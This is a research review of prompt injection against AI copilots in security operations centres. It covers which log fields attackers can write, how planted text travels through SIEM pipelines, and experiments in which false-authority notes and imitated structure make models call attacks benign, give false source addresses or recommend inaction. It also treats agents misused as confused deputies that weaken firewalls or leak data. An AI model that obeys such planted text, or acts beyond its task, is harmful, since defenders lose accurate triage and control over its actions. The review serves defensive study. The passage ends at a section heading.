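Microsoft's first randomised trial of Security Copilot gave half the participants access to it. Access was random, so differences between the groups are probably due to the copilot. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, recruited people from outside Microsoft and had them summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and choose a response in a practice environment. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* gives the number of security professionals as 147. Participants with the copilot finished 23% faster. Windows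 Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that, among analysts new to the job, those with the copilot were 26% faster and gave 44% more accurate responses.

Results were similar for IT administrators, who manage logins and devices. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that access to the copilot cut task time by about 30% and improved accuracy by about 35%, with larger gains on more complex tasks.

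Short exercises may not represent a normal working day, so Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied live operations at 89 organisations that had started using Security Copilot and 88 similar ones that had not. Across 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024, they measured the time from an analyst first opening an incident to marking it resolved, and compared how it changed in the two groups. They found no statistically significant difference in the first two months, but from the third month adopters' resolution times were about 30% shorter relative to the comparison group.

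This observational design can show that adoption and faster work went together, but not that the copilot caused the improvement. The organisations chose whether to adopt it. As Bono and colleagues point out, a SOC that had just received a larger budget might have bought the copilot and hired more analysts at the same time. The organisations that expected to benefit most were also the most likely to buy it, so others might gain less. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also measured speed, not whether analysts reached the right verdict, so an analyst who wrongly closed incidents more quickly would still improve the average.

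In a later randomised trial of speed and accuracy, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 outside analysts to judge 25 emails each, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some worked without the phishing triage agent, some saw its verdicts and explanations, and others received emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved. Bono then calculated that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent labelled malicious, as they do with the actual product, would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. About 83% of that gain came from the shorter queue and the rest from the verdicts and explanations.

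The 6.5 figure is optimistic because the agent made no mistakes on those 93 emails, only 11 of which were malicious. Bono therefore planted wrong verdicts to simulate an agent with 80% precision and recall, rates he describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples. With those errors and 20% of emails malicious, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

Recall of 80% means the agent closes one malicious email in five before any analyst sees it. Analysts working alone caught 79%. Analysts and the simulated agent together caught 70%, because analysts also overruled some of the agent's correct flags. That decline was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. Analysts who reviewed the agent's mistaken "not malicious" verdicts missed 46% of attacks, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent.

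*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports results from everyday use of Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which searches existing incidents for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed and raises new alerts about it. Tens of thousands of organisations have the agent. Over 120 days, customers at 208 of them graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. An investigation typically cost about $2 in model use and took 28 minutes when the agent handled one incident at a time.

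Customers chose which alerts to grade, so the sample may not be typical. They also could not grade alerts that the agent failed to raise. To estimate how much it missed, Freitas and Gharib hid the alerts for one stage of the attack in ten complex incidents and checked whether the agent could recover the missing activity from the raw records. Using GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one behind the alerts customers graded, the agent recovered about two-thirds of the missing activity. Nearly all the alerts it raised in that test were correct.

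### Logs with no text aimed at the model

In nearly all of these tests, the logs contained no text aimed at the model. They included text from attackers, such as the web addresses that scanning tools requested, but the attackers had written it to probe a server or deceive an employee. Microsoft's live data could have contained text written for a copilot, but neither of its studies of live operations checked for such text or measured its effect.

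The researchers acknowledge the gap. Eilertsen and colleagues list prompt injection as a problem that still needs work, and Tsegai and colleagues warn that AIDA may decide wrongly when an adversary has influenced the evidence. Freitas and Gharib note that attackers may control the telemetry their agent reads. They describe filters and output checks against prompt injection but do not report testing them. They leave to future research the problem of attackers who shape telemetry to confuse the model.

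Better triage may make an agent more dependent on text that attackers choose. According to AIDA's instructions for the Strategist, the requested URLs and the user-agent string are often the only signal available for a scan. The person running the scan can choose both. AIDA also closes alerts when it finds evidence that the activity was harmless, and an attacker who can write to the logs may be able to supply that evidence.

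## Which data that a copilot reads can an attacker write?

Outsiders normally can't edit a defender's logs, but they can make the defender's systems write new entries. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues call this telemetry injection in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. The outsider's action must produce a record, and at least one field in that record must contain something the outsider chose. Their paper is about AIOps, the use of AI agents to diagnose and repair faults in computer systems, but those agents read much of the same telemetry as a SOC copilot.

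Errors are a reliable way to meet both conditions, because developers want to know what caused them. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that finds the pages and functions of a web application and sends them malformed requests, putting chosen text in almost every field it can change. On a test application that imitates a social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. The researchers counted these by inspecting the application afterwards. A real attacker would not know which requests had worked, but would not need to, because sending all 120 takes almost no effort.

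### The sources one by one

In web logs, the visitor chooses the requested URL, the referrer (the page the visitor supposedly came from) and the User-Agent (the browser's description of itself). The server supplies the time and the response code. The sender's IP address is harder to choose, because the attacker must be able to send from it.

DNS turns names such as example.com into network addresses, and its logs record the names that computers looked up. Anyone who owns a domain can invent names under it, and an outsider can trigger the lookup, for example by sending an email from a domain that the company's mail server then checks. These names usually can't contain spaces, so an attacker has to join the words of a sentence together.

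Log entries for failed logins contain the username someone tried, which doesn't have to belong to a real account. Anyone who can reach the login page or service can therefore write to this field.

An attacker usually needs a foothold, meaning control of a computer or account inside the organisation, to write text into endpoint records. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) put text into the settings of a scheduled task on a compromised Windows test machine. An agent connected to Velociraptor, a forensic tool, received the text when it listed the machine's tasks. File names are a partial exception, because an attacker can choose the name of an email attachment, and endpoint software may record that name when an employee saves the file.

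Email is the easiest place for an attacker to write long text. The sender chooses the subject, body, links and attachments, and can hide text from the human reader by making it the same colour as the background.

Application error logs often include whatever input caused the error. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that an ordinary user of the application can therefore write to them without any cloud permissions. Audit logs record actions by signed-in accounts, and an attacker usually needs such an account to choose the names that appear there. Some monitoring services accept reports directly from visitors' browsers, which send them with a key published in the website's code. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the security company Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry, two such services.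 An outsider with a key can write a whole log entry instead of one field.

Many companies automatically turn web form submissions into support cases, so an attacker can write a ticket from outside. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a set of research demonstrations, describes finding hundreds of such forms through ordinary Google searches. According to Pasquini and colleagues, a ticket gives an attacker the most control, because it can determine both when an agent starts work and what problem the agent starts with.

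Threat intelligence describes the domains, servers and files that attackers use, often using details the attackers wrote. Nakajima placed text in the response headers of a web server, and the agent picked it up while gathering background on a suspicious connection. A malware author controls nearly everything in a sample, including text that the program never uses. Nakajima cites one that contained a passage addressed to AI analysis tools.

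| Data source | Fields an attacker can write | Access needed | Usual length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web logs | Requested address, User-Agent, referrer | None | None in the HTTP standard; common server defaults allow about 8,000 characters |
| DNS logs | Names looked up | None, if the attacker can cause a lookup | 253 characters, with at most 63 between dots |
| Failed logins | Attempted username; on Windows, also the domain | None beyond reaching the login service | Varies; Windows kept at least 120 characters in each field |
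| Endpoint records | Process names, command lines, file names, scheduled tasks | Usually a foothold | About 255 characters for a file name; thousands for a command line |
| Email | Subject, body, links, attachment names | None | No practical limit for the body |
| Cloud error logs | Input that caused an error; whole entries with an exposed key | None or an ordinary user account | Set by the application and the log service |
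| Cloud audit logs | Names given to resources, client descriptions | Usually a cloud account | Set by the field |
| Tickets | Title, description, attachments | None through a public form; otherwise an ordinary account | Set by the form |
| Threat intelligence | Domain names, server response headers | None, but the SOC must look them up | Varies by source |
| Malware samples | File contents, including comments and unused text | None, if the attacker can deliver the file | No practical limit |

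### How much text fits in a failed Windows login?

Documented limits on field length can be misleading. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a researcher at SpiderLabs, LevelBlue's security research team, describes looking for a place to put text in event 4625, which Windows records when a login fails. Online documentation suggested that a username could have at most 20 characters, but when he tried to log in with a 30-character name, the event contained all 30.

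He then put 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field, and Windows kept all 240, about forty words of English. He didn't try longer values, so the limit may be higher. The documented figure probably applies to accounts that exist, whereas a failed login can name an account that nobody could create.

The test covered only what Windows wrote to its own event log, and a SIEM could still shorten the fields later. The attacker also has to reach a Windows login service, which companies usually don't expose to the internet, so this route is most useful to someone already inside the network. In a follow-up, LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the researcher named Microsoft as the vendor he had contacted. Microsoft decided the behaviour did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

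### From the search box to the context window

The person probing the web shop can add an ordinary English sentence to a request, either among the search words or in the User-Agent header. As Pandey and Bhujang point out, a single request can then contain both the attack and text meant to influence how the attack is interpreted.

Many companies put a web application firewall in front of their sites to block requests that look like attacks. The firewall detects the SQL and returns an error page, so the request never reaches the shop's server. It still logs the request so that staff can check what was blocked and whether the block was correct. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports Tenet's finding that a security configuration recommended by Cloudflare, which runs such a firewall, blocked a bad request and logged it word for word. Blocking protects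 the database but doesn't keep the sentence out of the logs. It may even draw attention to the record, since an analyst might ask a copilot to explain a blocked attack.

Some text is lost at this first stage. A web server's standard access log records the requested address but not the body of the request, where many forms put what a visitor typed. If the shop's search form works that way, the access log would not contain the sentence, although the firewall or an application error might still record it.

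Next, the SIEM parses the record, splitting it into fields. A good parser keeps the sentence in the field where it arrived but doesn't change the words. Some newer tools use an LLM for this step. Sieve, the system in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), has a model work out a log's format from sample lines and write code to search it. The samples could include an attacker's line, which the model would then read before the search began. The paper acknowledges this risk, and Sieve's prompt tells the model to treat the samples only as examples of format.

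Normalisation, which standardises field names and values, can remove an attacker's text by replacing a long value with a short category. For example, a SIEM might reduce a User-Agent to "Chrome on Windows", dropping any sentence the attacker had added. Many SIEMs also keep the original value, and the copilot still receives the attacker's text if it retrieves that version. Minor changes to the text may not stop the attack. LevelBlue's researcher mostly wrote his test text with underscores instead of spaces, and the models still altered their summaries as instructed.

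Truncation cuts values that exceed a length limit. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* reports that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, logged unfiltered header values even before a connection was complete. An update now cleans or shortens them. However, an ordinary Chrome User-Agent is about 110 characters long, so a limit strict enough to exclude a short sentence would also cut off genuine values.

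When the SQL rule matches, the SIEM copies selected fields into an alert. If it merges all forty requests into one alert with a single example, the sentence reaches the alert only if that example contains it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design that passes on a structured incident instead of the raw alert. This keeps attacker text out only if the structured incident omits the fields containing that text, but in an SQL injection alert, one of those fields is the search address, which the analyst needs most.

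A copilot usually fetches the logs behind an alert, so it can retrieve text that the alert left out, but it can also miss that text. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured this with a log summariser that searches for relevant lines and passes them to one of five small open models. With 50 log lines, a single planted line reached the model in every run, but with 100 it never did. When the researchers disguised the line as a security event, it never reached the model with 50 lines but did in every run with 100.

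That irregular pattern probably reflects how this search tool ranked the lines more than it reflects a safe volume of logs. A copilot that fetched every request from the suspicious address would find the attacker's line each time. The researchers also warn that analysts often narrow an investigation to a few suspicious records, which leaves few other lines for the copilot to retrieve instead of the attacker's.

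*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by John Seymour of Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM. Seymour also tested whether text in each field reached the agents built on the SIEM and changed what they did. His work fills a gap left by studies with synthetic logs, since Pandey and Bhujang note that truncation and normalisation in real logs could either help or hinder an attacker. Seymour reports in the abstract that everyday log fields can carry injections to agents, which is good evidence that the path exists in practice. But the abstract doesn't name the fields or give rates, so it doesn't show how many fields are exposed or how often injections succeed.

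Wilson's DEF CON 34 poster, *The Weight of Evidence*, tested a representative triage agent by altering one piece of evidence at a time, and found that a single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict.

### When attacker text returns as trusted material

A copilot's output often becomes input for something else. Its summary of the web-shop alert may repeat the visitor's sentence or a conclusion based on it. If the SOC saves that summary, a copilot may retrieve it months later while investigating a similar alert. The field name in the original log at least indicated that a visitor had supplied the text, but the saved summary looks like the SOC's own work. It has lost its provenance, the record of where data came from and who could have written it.

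Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026), which reports on a survey of agents in IT operations, describes how an attacker who corrupts runbooks (written repair procedures) or incident histories can bias an agent's later diagnoses without touching the current logs.

An agent's long-term memory provides a similar route. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, demonstrates this with an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. Text in outside content caused the agent to save an attacker's instructions to its memory, where they could affect later sessions. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in their "Summarize with AI" buttons that tell an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This is only indirect evidence about SOC copilots, because users have to click the buttons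 and the aim is promotion, but it shows that attempts to write to assistants' memories also happen outside the laboratory.

An attacker's text can also pass from one agent to another within minutes. In one Tenet demonstration described by SC Media, the researchers sent Sentry a false error report with a proposed fix. When Cursor, a coding assistant, queried Sentry about the error, Sentry's agent, Seer, analysed the report and returned the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then treated the fix as advice from a trusted tool.

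Each step can make the text more convincing. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added accurate details to a false diagnosis. In one run, the agent included the exact web server version, which the attacker's text had not mentioned. A person or agent who received only that diagnosis would see correct internal facts supporting a false cause.

### Forged records, instructions, explanations and decoys

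Classic log forging attacks the structure of a log. If a program logs a visitor's input without cleaning it, the visitor can include a line break followed by text that looks like a new entry, perhaps a successful login that never happened. The fake entry can mislead a person or an ordinary program, with no LLM involved. Developers can prevent this by encoding special characters, so that everything the visitor typed stays inside its field.

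An injected instruction can sit inside a well-formed record and tell the model what to conclude or do, for example to describe an attack as harmless. Encoding special characters does not help much, because the harm comes from the words themselves. Nakajima combined the two techniques by pairing an instruction with punctuation that imitated the end of a tool's reply, so that the model would misjudge where the data stopped.

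Pasquini and colleagues wrote false explanations that pair a plausible cause for a fault with a matching repair. In such an entry, an attacker might blame missing pages on outdated server software and mention an update from a source the attacker controls. An agent whose job is to find causes and repairs has reason to use this information, even though the entry contains no command. A filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI may not flag the entry, because real error messages sometimes suggest repairs too.

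Flooding relies on the number of events rather than their wording. An attacker can create many harmless-looking events to hide a real intrusion, or many alarming ones to occupy the analysts. *NLLog* (2026), which presents an anomaly detector for SOCs, explains that when software averages over a session, each ordinary event moves the average closer to normal, so enough padding can hide a few malicious events. Help Net Security describes a variant against knowledge bases, where an attacker stalls incident response by adding documents that cause an agent to refuse its task.

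Flooding can interfere with an attacker's other methods, since decoys may push a planted sentence out of the search results. It can also support them. In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues designed, a burst of requests for missing pages raises the alert that starts the agent and creates the errors that the attacker's false explanation is meant to account for.

### Why a SOC can't simply delete these fields

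The shop's search field contains the SQL fragments that made the request an attack. Without that field, the copilot would have a record that a rule had matched but could not check whether the match was correct.

The same is true on endpoints. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) presents an LLM system for detecting intrusions and selects command lines, process paths and file paths because they hold key information about an attack. An intruder with a foothold can choose all three. *Beyond Collection* (2026), a study of how well logging standards capture signs of known vulnerabilities, counts a field that is missing or recorded in too little detail as a detection gap. One of its examples is Shellshock, a 2014 flaw that attackers often exploited by putting commands in web headers such as the User-Agent. A log without those headers could contain no sign of the attack.

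Removing user-written text may be more practical in IT operations than in a SOC. Pasquini and colleagues propose sanitising telemetry in IT operations because, they argue, text from users plays only a small part in diagnosing ordinary faults. An agent can often trace an outage through error codes and memory use without knowing what a visitor typed. In a SOC, however, the visitor's text is often the attack under investigation.

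## How can text in a log change what a copilot reports?

A copilot that only reads and reports can still cause harm, because analysts use its verdicts and summaries to decide what to investigate. An attacker who gets a sentence into a log may be able to change those verdicts and summaries without altering any record in the SIEM.

### Why the model can't reliably tell evidence from instructions

Software labels each piece of text given to the model with its source, such as the developer, the user or a tool. When an agent searches the SIEM, the log entries normally arrive as tool output, though simpler copilots paste them into the user's message. Developers train models to follow what the user writes and to treat tool output only as information.

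In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these markers matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then took messages that people had written to chatbots, marked them as tool output, and ran the classifier again. In four open models, it still assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the user role, because the style of the text outweighed the marker.

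The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send a private file to an outside server, using a command hidden in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. Stating that the user had written the command was one of the most effective ways to raise that score.

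These experiments did not use security logs, and the four models were mid-sized, so the largest models may behave differently. But they suggest why a log entry that sounds like a note from the security team could influence a copilot even when software has labelled it as data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the missing separation between instructions and data into the model.

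Perfectly separating instructions from data would solve only part of the problem, because a copilot has to use log entries as evidence, and those entries can be false. If an attacker labels a command line as part of an approved repair, the model can treat that label purely as data and still conclude that the activity was harmless.

### How a report can go wrong

An attacker's most obvious aim is to have the copilot call a real attack harmless, but a smaller change can be enough to help the attacker. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of LLMs that analyse suspected malware, notes that analysts often work through samples in order of verdict. Text that lowers a verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious" therefore delays the analyst's review, even though the sample stays in the queue.

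An attacker can also change the details in a copilot's report without changing its verdict. A LevelBlue researcher showed this in August 2025 with three demonstrations, each on a different unnamed model. He told each model that it was a SOC assistant, gave it a log extract containing text he had written, and asked for a summary.

In the first demonstration, he put the text in the User-Agent of a web request, and the summary gave a false source address. It worked again when he moved the text to the requested URL. In the second, he put similar text in the username of a failed login to a Linux server, and the summary again named the wrong source. In each case the text also included an instruction not to mention the change, and the summary left it out. An analyst who trusted the summary would look up, and perhaps block, an address unrelated to the event.

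In the third demonstration, the researcher split his text between the username and domain fields of a failed Windows login. The copilot reported that the attempt came from a workstation in the payroll department and recommended investigating the false source address for signs of compromise. He intended this as a decoy, so that analysts would examine the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere.

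These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works, because LevelBlue published one successful summary for each case and no failure rate. The models had no warning that log fields might contain instructions. The original records still held the correct address and workstation, so an analyst who opened them would have found the error.

Attackers can also tamper with the advice in a summary. Emerging Evaluations Project planted text that made a log summariser tell analysts to report an incident to the attacker's email address. Anyone who followed that advice would have told the attacker what the SOC had found.

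Finally, the copilot may never reach a conclusion. Seymour lists this "denial of analysis", suppressed detections and decoy investigations among the effects of injected telemetry. Planted text could presumably cause it by triggering a refusal, by making the agent run searches until it reaches its limit, or by causing a reply that other software can't parse. A failed analysis is probably less useful to an attacker than a false verdict, because it gives someone a reason to investigate.

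### The Watchtower experiment

*Poisoning the Watchtower* measures several of these failures under controlled conditions. Pandey and Bhujang assume an outside attacker who can send traffic to an organisation's public services but has no account, no access to its internal network and no way to edit logs afterwards. The attacker knows that an LLM will probably read the logs but doesn't know its instructions. The copilot has no tools and can only produce text.

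The researchers generated logs from templates, using the field names and attack scenarios of two public datasets. Each test condition had 200 logs, and 120 of them recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password attacks and scanning. The researchers added misleading text to one attacker-controlled field in each of those 120 logs and left the harmless logs unchanged. The copilot was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and it processed one log at a time.

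The tests used four kinds of text. The first was a direct order to the model to disregard its instructions and call the log benign. The second posed as a note from a SOC administrator or team lead who had already cleared the entry. The third copied the formatting that marks the end of a log, then added what looked like a finished verdict. The fourth was an order with a prefix that made it look like encoded data.

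The model classified each log, summarised it, or recommended a response. For classification, an attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log benign. For summaries, it succeeded if the model accepted the planted text, left out the malicious activity, or called the activity harmless despite contrary evidence in the log. For recommendations, it succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation.

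Pandey and Bhujang repeated every combination with four defences:

- The plain prompt gave the model a role and the log fields as one run of text.
- Tagged fields put each value inside a labelled tag and told the model that the values were untrusted data.
- The keyword filter kept the tags and also replaced suspicious phrases before the model received the log.
- Fixed outputs kept the tags but not the filter, and forced each answer into a set label or a prewritten sentence.

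Direct orders did not make the model label any of the 120 malicious logs benign under any of the four defences. With the plain prompt, however, false authority caused it to label 68% of them benign, or about 82 logs. Ordinary mistakes probably don't explain this, because the model labelled no logs benign when the same templates carried direct or disguised orders.

Disguised orders failed on every task, but they were ordinary English with a misleading prefix, so this doesn't show how the model would handle real encoding. Direct orders occasionally affected summaries and recommendations, at most 15% of the time. The table gives success rates for the two kinds of text that worked best.

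| Task and planted text | Plain prompt | Tagged fields | Keyword filter | Fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Verdict, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

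Across all tasks and all four kinds of text, the average attack success rate was 26.6% with the plain prompt, 17.3% with tagged fields, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages understate the risk because half of the combinations used direct or disguised orders, which rarely worked. The average of only the rates in the table fell from 50.5% with the plain prompt to 23.5% with fixed outputs. These higher figures are more realistic because an attacker would choose a method that works.

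### Why summaries were easier to corrupt than verdicts

With the same model and plain prompt, imitated structure corrupted 96% of summaries but changed only 17% of verdicts. A verdict is a single choice, and these logs contained obvious signs of an attack. To write a summary, the model also has to choose which facts to include and how seriously to describe them, and planted text can affect either choice. In Pandey and Bhujang's example, the log contained a clear SQL injection attempt, but the model called it routine application traffic.

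Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A verdict counted as corrupted only if it changed to "benign", while a summary failed if it omitted the attack, played it down or repeated a false conclusion. The broader definition for summaries is reasonable, because a summary that leaves out the attack can mislead an analyst as much as a wrong label.

Imitated structure also makes corrupted summaries hard to detect automatically. By Pandey and Bhujang's count, none of the summaries it corrupted gave an explicit benign label, so software that checked only for that label would have missed them all. The count may not be exact, since the example they print describes the log as benign.

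A corrupted summary can also lead to a wrong verdict. In a workflow like that of Eilertsen and colleagues, the final model call produces the verdict from the summary alone, so it lacks the evidence to correct an omission.

### Why fixed outputs did worse than tags alone

Log text that claimed false authority changed 15% of verdicts when tagged fields were the only defence, but 33% when the researchers added fixed outputs. This increase of 18 percentage points, or about 22 of 120 logs, is well beyond the study's margin of error of seven to nine points. The smaller rise to 22% with the keyword filter could be due to chance.

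Pandey and Bhujang point out that fixed outputs only restrict what the model writes after it has processed the false claim. They add that when the model must make a binary choice, the claim can push more decisions towards benign. These points explain why fixed outputs didn't remove the problem, but they don't fully explain why fixed outputs made it worse. Tagged fields alone didn't remove the false claim either, and the study describes its method as using three labels, including "suspicious", rather than two.

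One possible explanation is that a free-form answer can include conflicting evidence. The model might write that an entry looks like an attack despite a note that an administrator approved it, and the scoring would not count that answer as benign. With a fixed label, the model has to choose one verdict. The study did not test this explanation.

Fixed outputs did help with summaries, where they reduced the success rate of imitated structure from 75% with tagged fields alone to 38%. A restricted format can help with one task and hurt another, so a SOC would need to test it on the specific task it plans to use it for.

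### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

The Watchtower results come from one small, fairly old model. The logs were simpler than real ones, and because the 120 logs shared templates, they varied less than 120 separate attacks would. The attacker made one attempt per log and never adjusted the text after a failure, so the results probably understate what a persistent attacker could do.

The study shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research and compared its predictions with GPT-4o mini's answers. The simulation predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of verdicts with the plain prompt, but they suppressed none. The 68% and 96% figures could become just as outdated.

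The closest test on newer models supports that caution. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems and told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 to triage alerts and treat every field as untrusted data. Canale ran the same attacks with and without planted text, mostly direct orders. Even with text in every field the attacker could write, Flash-Lite closed only one attack because of it and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none, and it rated some altered cases as more malicious.

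Canale then used another model as an attacker that could see each verdict and try again. Its successful attempts were mostly cover stories, such as a command line that described a debugging tool as part of an authorised repair. Flash-Lite had already closed 19 of the 46 attacks without any planted text. The attacker got it to close 22% of the rest on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text. The attacker got it to close 17% of the rest on the first attempt, and three more attempts added none.

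Gemini 4 was therefore harder to mislead, but the sample was small. The 17% is four attacks, and Canale reports that about 10% of verdicts changed anyway in the earlier test, so one or two of the four may have been due to chance. For both models, ordinary errors were at least as common as the errors the attacker caused on a first attempt. An outside attacker would not normally see a SOC's verdicts but could rehearse against a similar model beforehand.

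In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production LLMs on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average before the researchers added defences. Splitting the text across several entries, so that no single entry looked suspicious to a filter, still worked 76.4% of the time.

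The gap between Karanjai and colleagues' 83.4% and Canale's near-zero result for planted instructions probably has several causes. Karanjai and colleagues measured success against four aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, leaking information and taking over the output. Canale counted only attacks that the model wrongly closed, and warned the model about untrusted fields from the start. The two studies also tested different models. Neither figure is a general success rate for log injection.

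In an informal test in April 2026, Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool* ran 18 events, eight with planted text, through open models small enough to run on a local computer. Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the newest, flagged four of the eight as threats and described them as attempts to manipulate an AI. But it accepted a message that was presented as coming from the security team and treated a polite note about a password change as routine.

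Some models described an attack correctly and still rated it harmless. Qwen 3.5 identified one web request as a command injection attack, then gave it the lowest severity because the attacker's text described it as a test. The larger of two Gemma 4 models reported that a domain name contained instructions, but still classified the event as informational. A copilot can therefore give an analyst an accurate description with the wrong severity rating. Someone who reads the description may catch the mistake, but software that sorts alerts only by severity will miss it.

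The test used only eight planted texts and few repeat runs, so it can't give reliable rates. Its results also don't support its title very well, since Qwen 3.5 flagged more of the planted texts than the older models did. Similarly, the stronger Gemini model resisted better in Canale's results.

The number of logs in the context window also matters. In Emerging Evaluations Project's test of older models, a single planted line corrupted 60.4% of summaries when the collection held ten log lines but none when it held 50, even though the line still reached the model. Watchtower's model processed one log at a time, which may be close to the best case for an attacker. A copilot that summarises a large batch could be less exposed, but not during a narrow investigation where it reads only a few logs.

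These tests suggest that simple orders now fail against some stronger models, but false authority and plausible explanations remain a problem. There is less evidence about summaries. Canale and Wolf Solutions both scored verdicts, so their results don't show whether newer models would avoid the 96% failure rate that Pandey and Bhujang found.

### The web-shop alert, with one sentence added

Suppose the only change is that the person probing the web shop adds a sentence to the search words, claiming that the requests are part of a security test the company has approved. The table compares the copilot's original summary with an invented example of what it might write if it accepted the claim.

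| | Clean summary | Misled summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One outside address sent forty requests in three minutes | An approved security test sent forty requests in three minutes |
| Content | Every request had SQL in the search field | The requests contained SQL test input |
| Result | The server returned an error page each time | The server returned an error page each time |
| Verdict | Genuine attack attempt, no sign of success | Harmless, authorised activity |
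| Next step | Block the address and have developers check the search page | None |

The number of requests, the timing, the SQL and the server's responses in the misleading summary all match the logs, which makes its one false claim easier to accept. Opening two or three of the log lines, as the analyst did before, might not reveal the mistake, because a real security test would also send SQL to the search page. The analyst would have to notice that the claim came from the search field, or ask the shop whether it had arranged a test.

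These forty requests failed, so calling them harmless does no immediate damage. But it also means nobody blocks the address or checks the search page, so the prober can come back and look for a flaw elsewhere in the shop.

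## What can an attacker achieve when the copilot can act?

If a copilot only writes reports, an attacker who misleads it still needs an analyst to act on the mistake. A copilot that can call tools may take the harmful step itself, using permissions the SOC gave it, so the attacker needs no password or account.

### How the agent becomes the attacker's deputy

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. A program with broad permissions acts for someone who has none because it doesn't distinguish that person's requests from its owner's. Developers can usually fix an ordinary program by making it check who made each request. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they have no equivalent fix. On this view, it is safest to assume that anyone who can mislead the model can do anything its tools allow.

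Suppose the web shop's SOC lets its copilot change firewall rules. The person probing the search box can't log in to the firewall, but the copilot can change its rules and also reads that person's search words. If those words lead the copilot to add the person's IP address to a list of trusted visitors, the firewall will apply the change because the request came from an authorised account.

Ordinary access controls are poor at catching this. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which studies agents on shared supercomputers, gives the example of a researcher who belongs to two projects and asks an agent why a job in one of them failed. Text in the job's log leads the agent to read the other project's files. The researcher's account can read both projects' files, so the operating system may record only normal activity. The agent has gone beyond its task, but the access controls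 check only what the account is allowed to do. The same gap exists if a SOC agent's account can isolate any computer in the company, whichever alert the agent is working on.

### Weakened defences, disruptive containment and disclosure

The attacker's gain depends on which tools the copilot can use. An agent that can change settings might weaken the organisation's defences by opening a firewall, installing unsafe software or adding an exception to a detection rule. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, includes a task in which an attacker uses planted text to try to make the agent turn off a computer's firewall and automatic security updates. The attacker benefits later, by exploiting the weakness, and until then the change may look like routine maintenance.

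A copilot that can contain threats might use a legitimate security tool on the wrong target. It could isolate a payment server, disable an administrator's account or block an address the company depends on. The attacker doesn't have to break in to cause this damage. If the text in the web shop's logs led the copilot to attribute the forty requests to the shop's payment provider, it might block the provider's address, which could stop sales.

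To disclose confidential data, a copilot needs a tool that reads the data and a way to send it out, such as email. *LivePI* tests this with a request, disguised as ordinary coordination, to forward private emails to an outsider. Read-only permissions don't fully prevent disclosure, because an agent that can look up a web address on an outside server can include confidential data in the address. A SOC copilot could disclose information useful to an attacker, including which computers are vulnerable and how much the defenders know about an intrusion.

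### A false cause with a harmful repair

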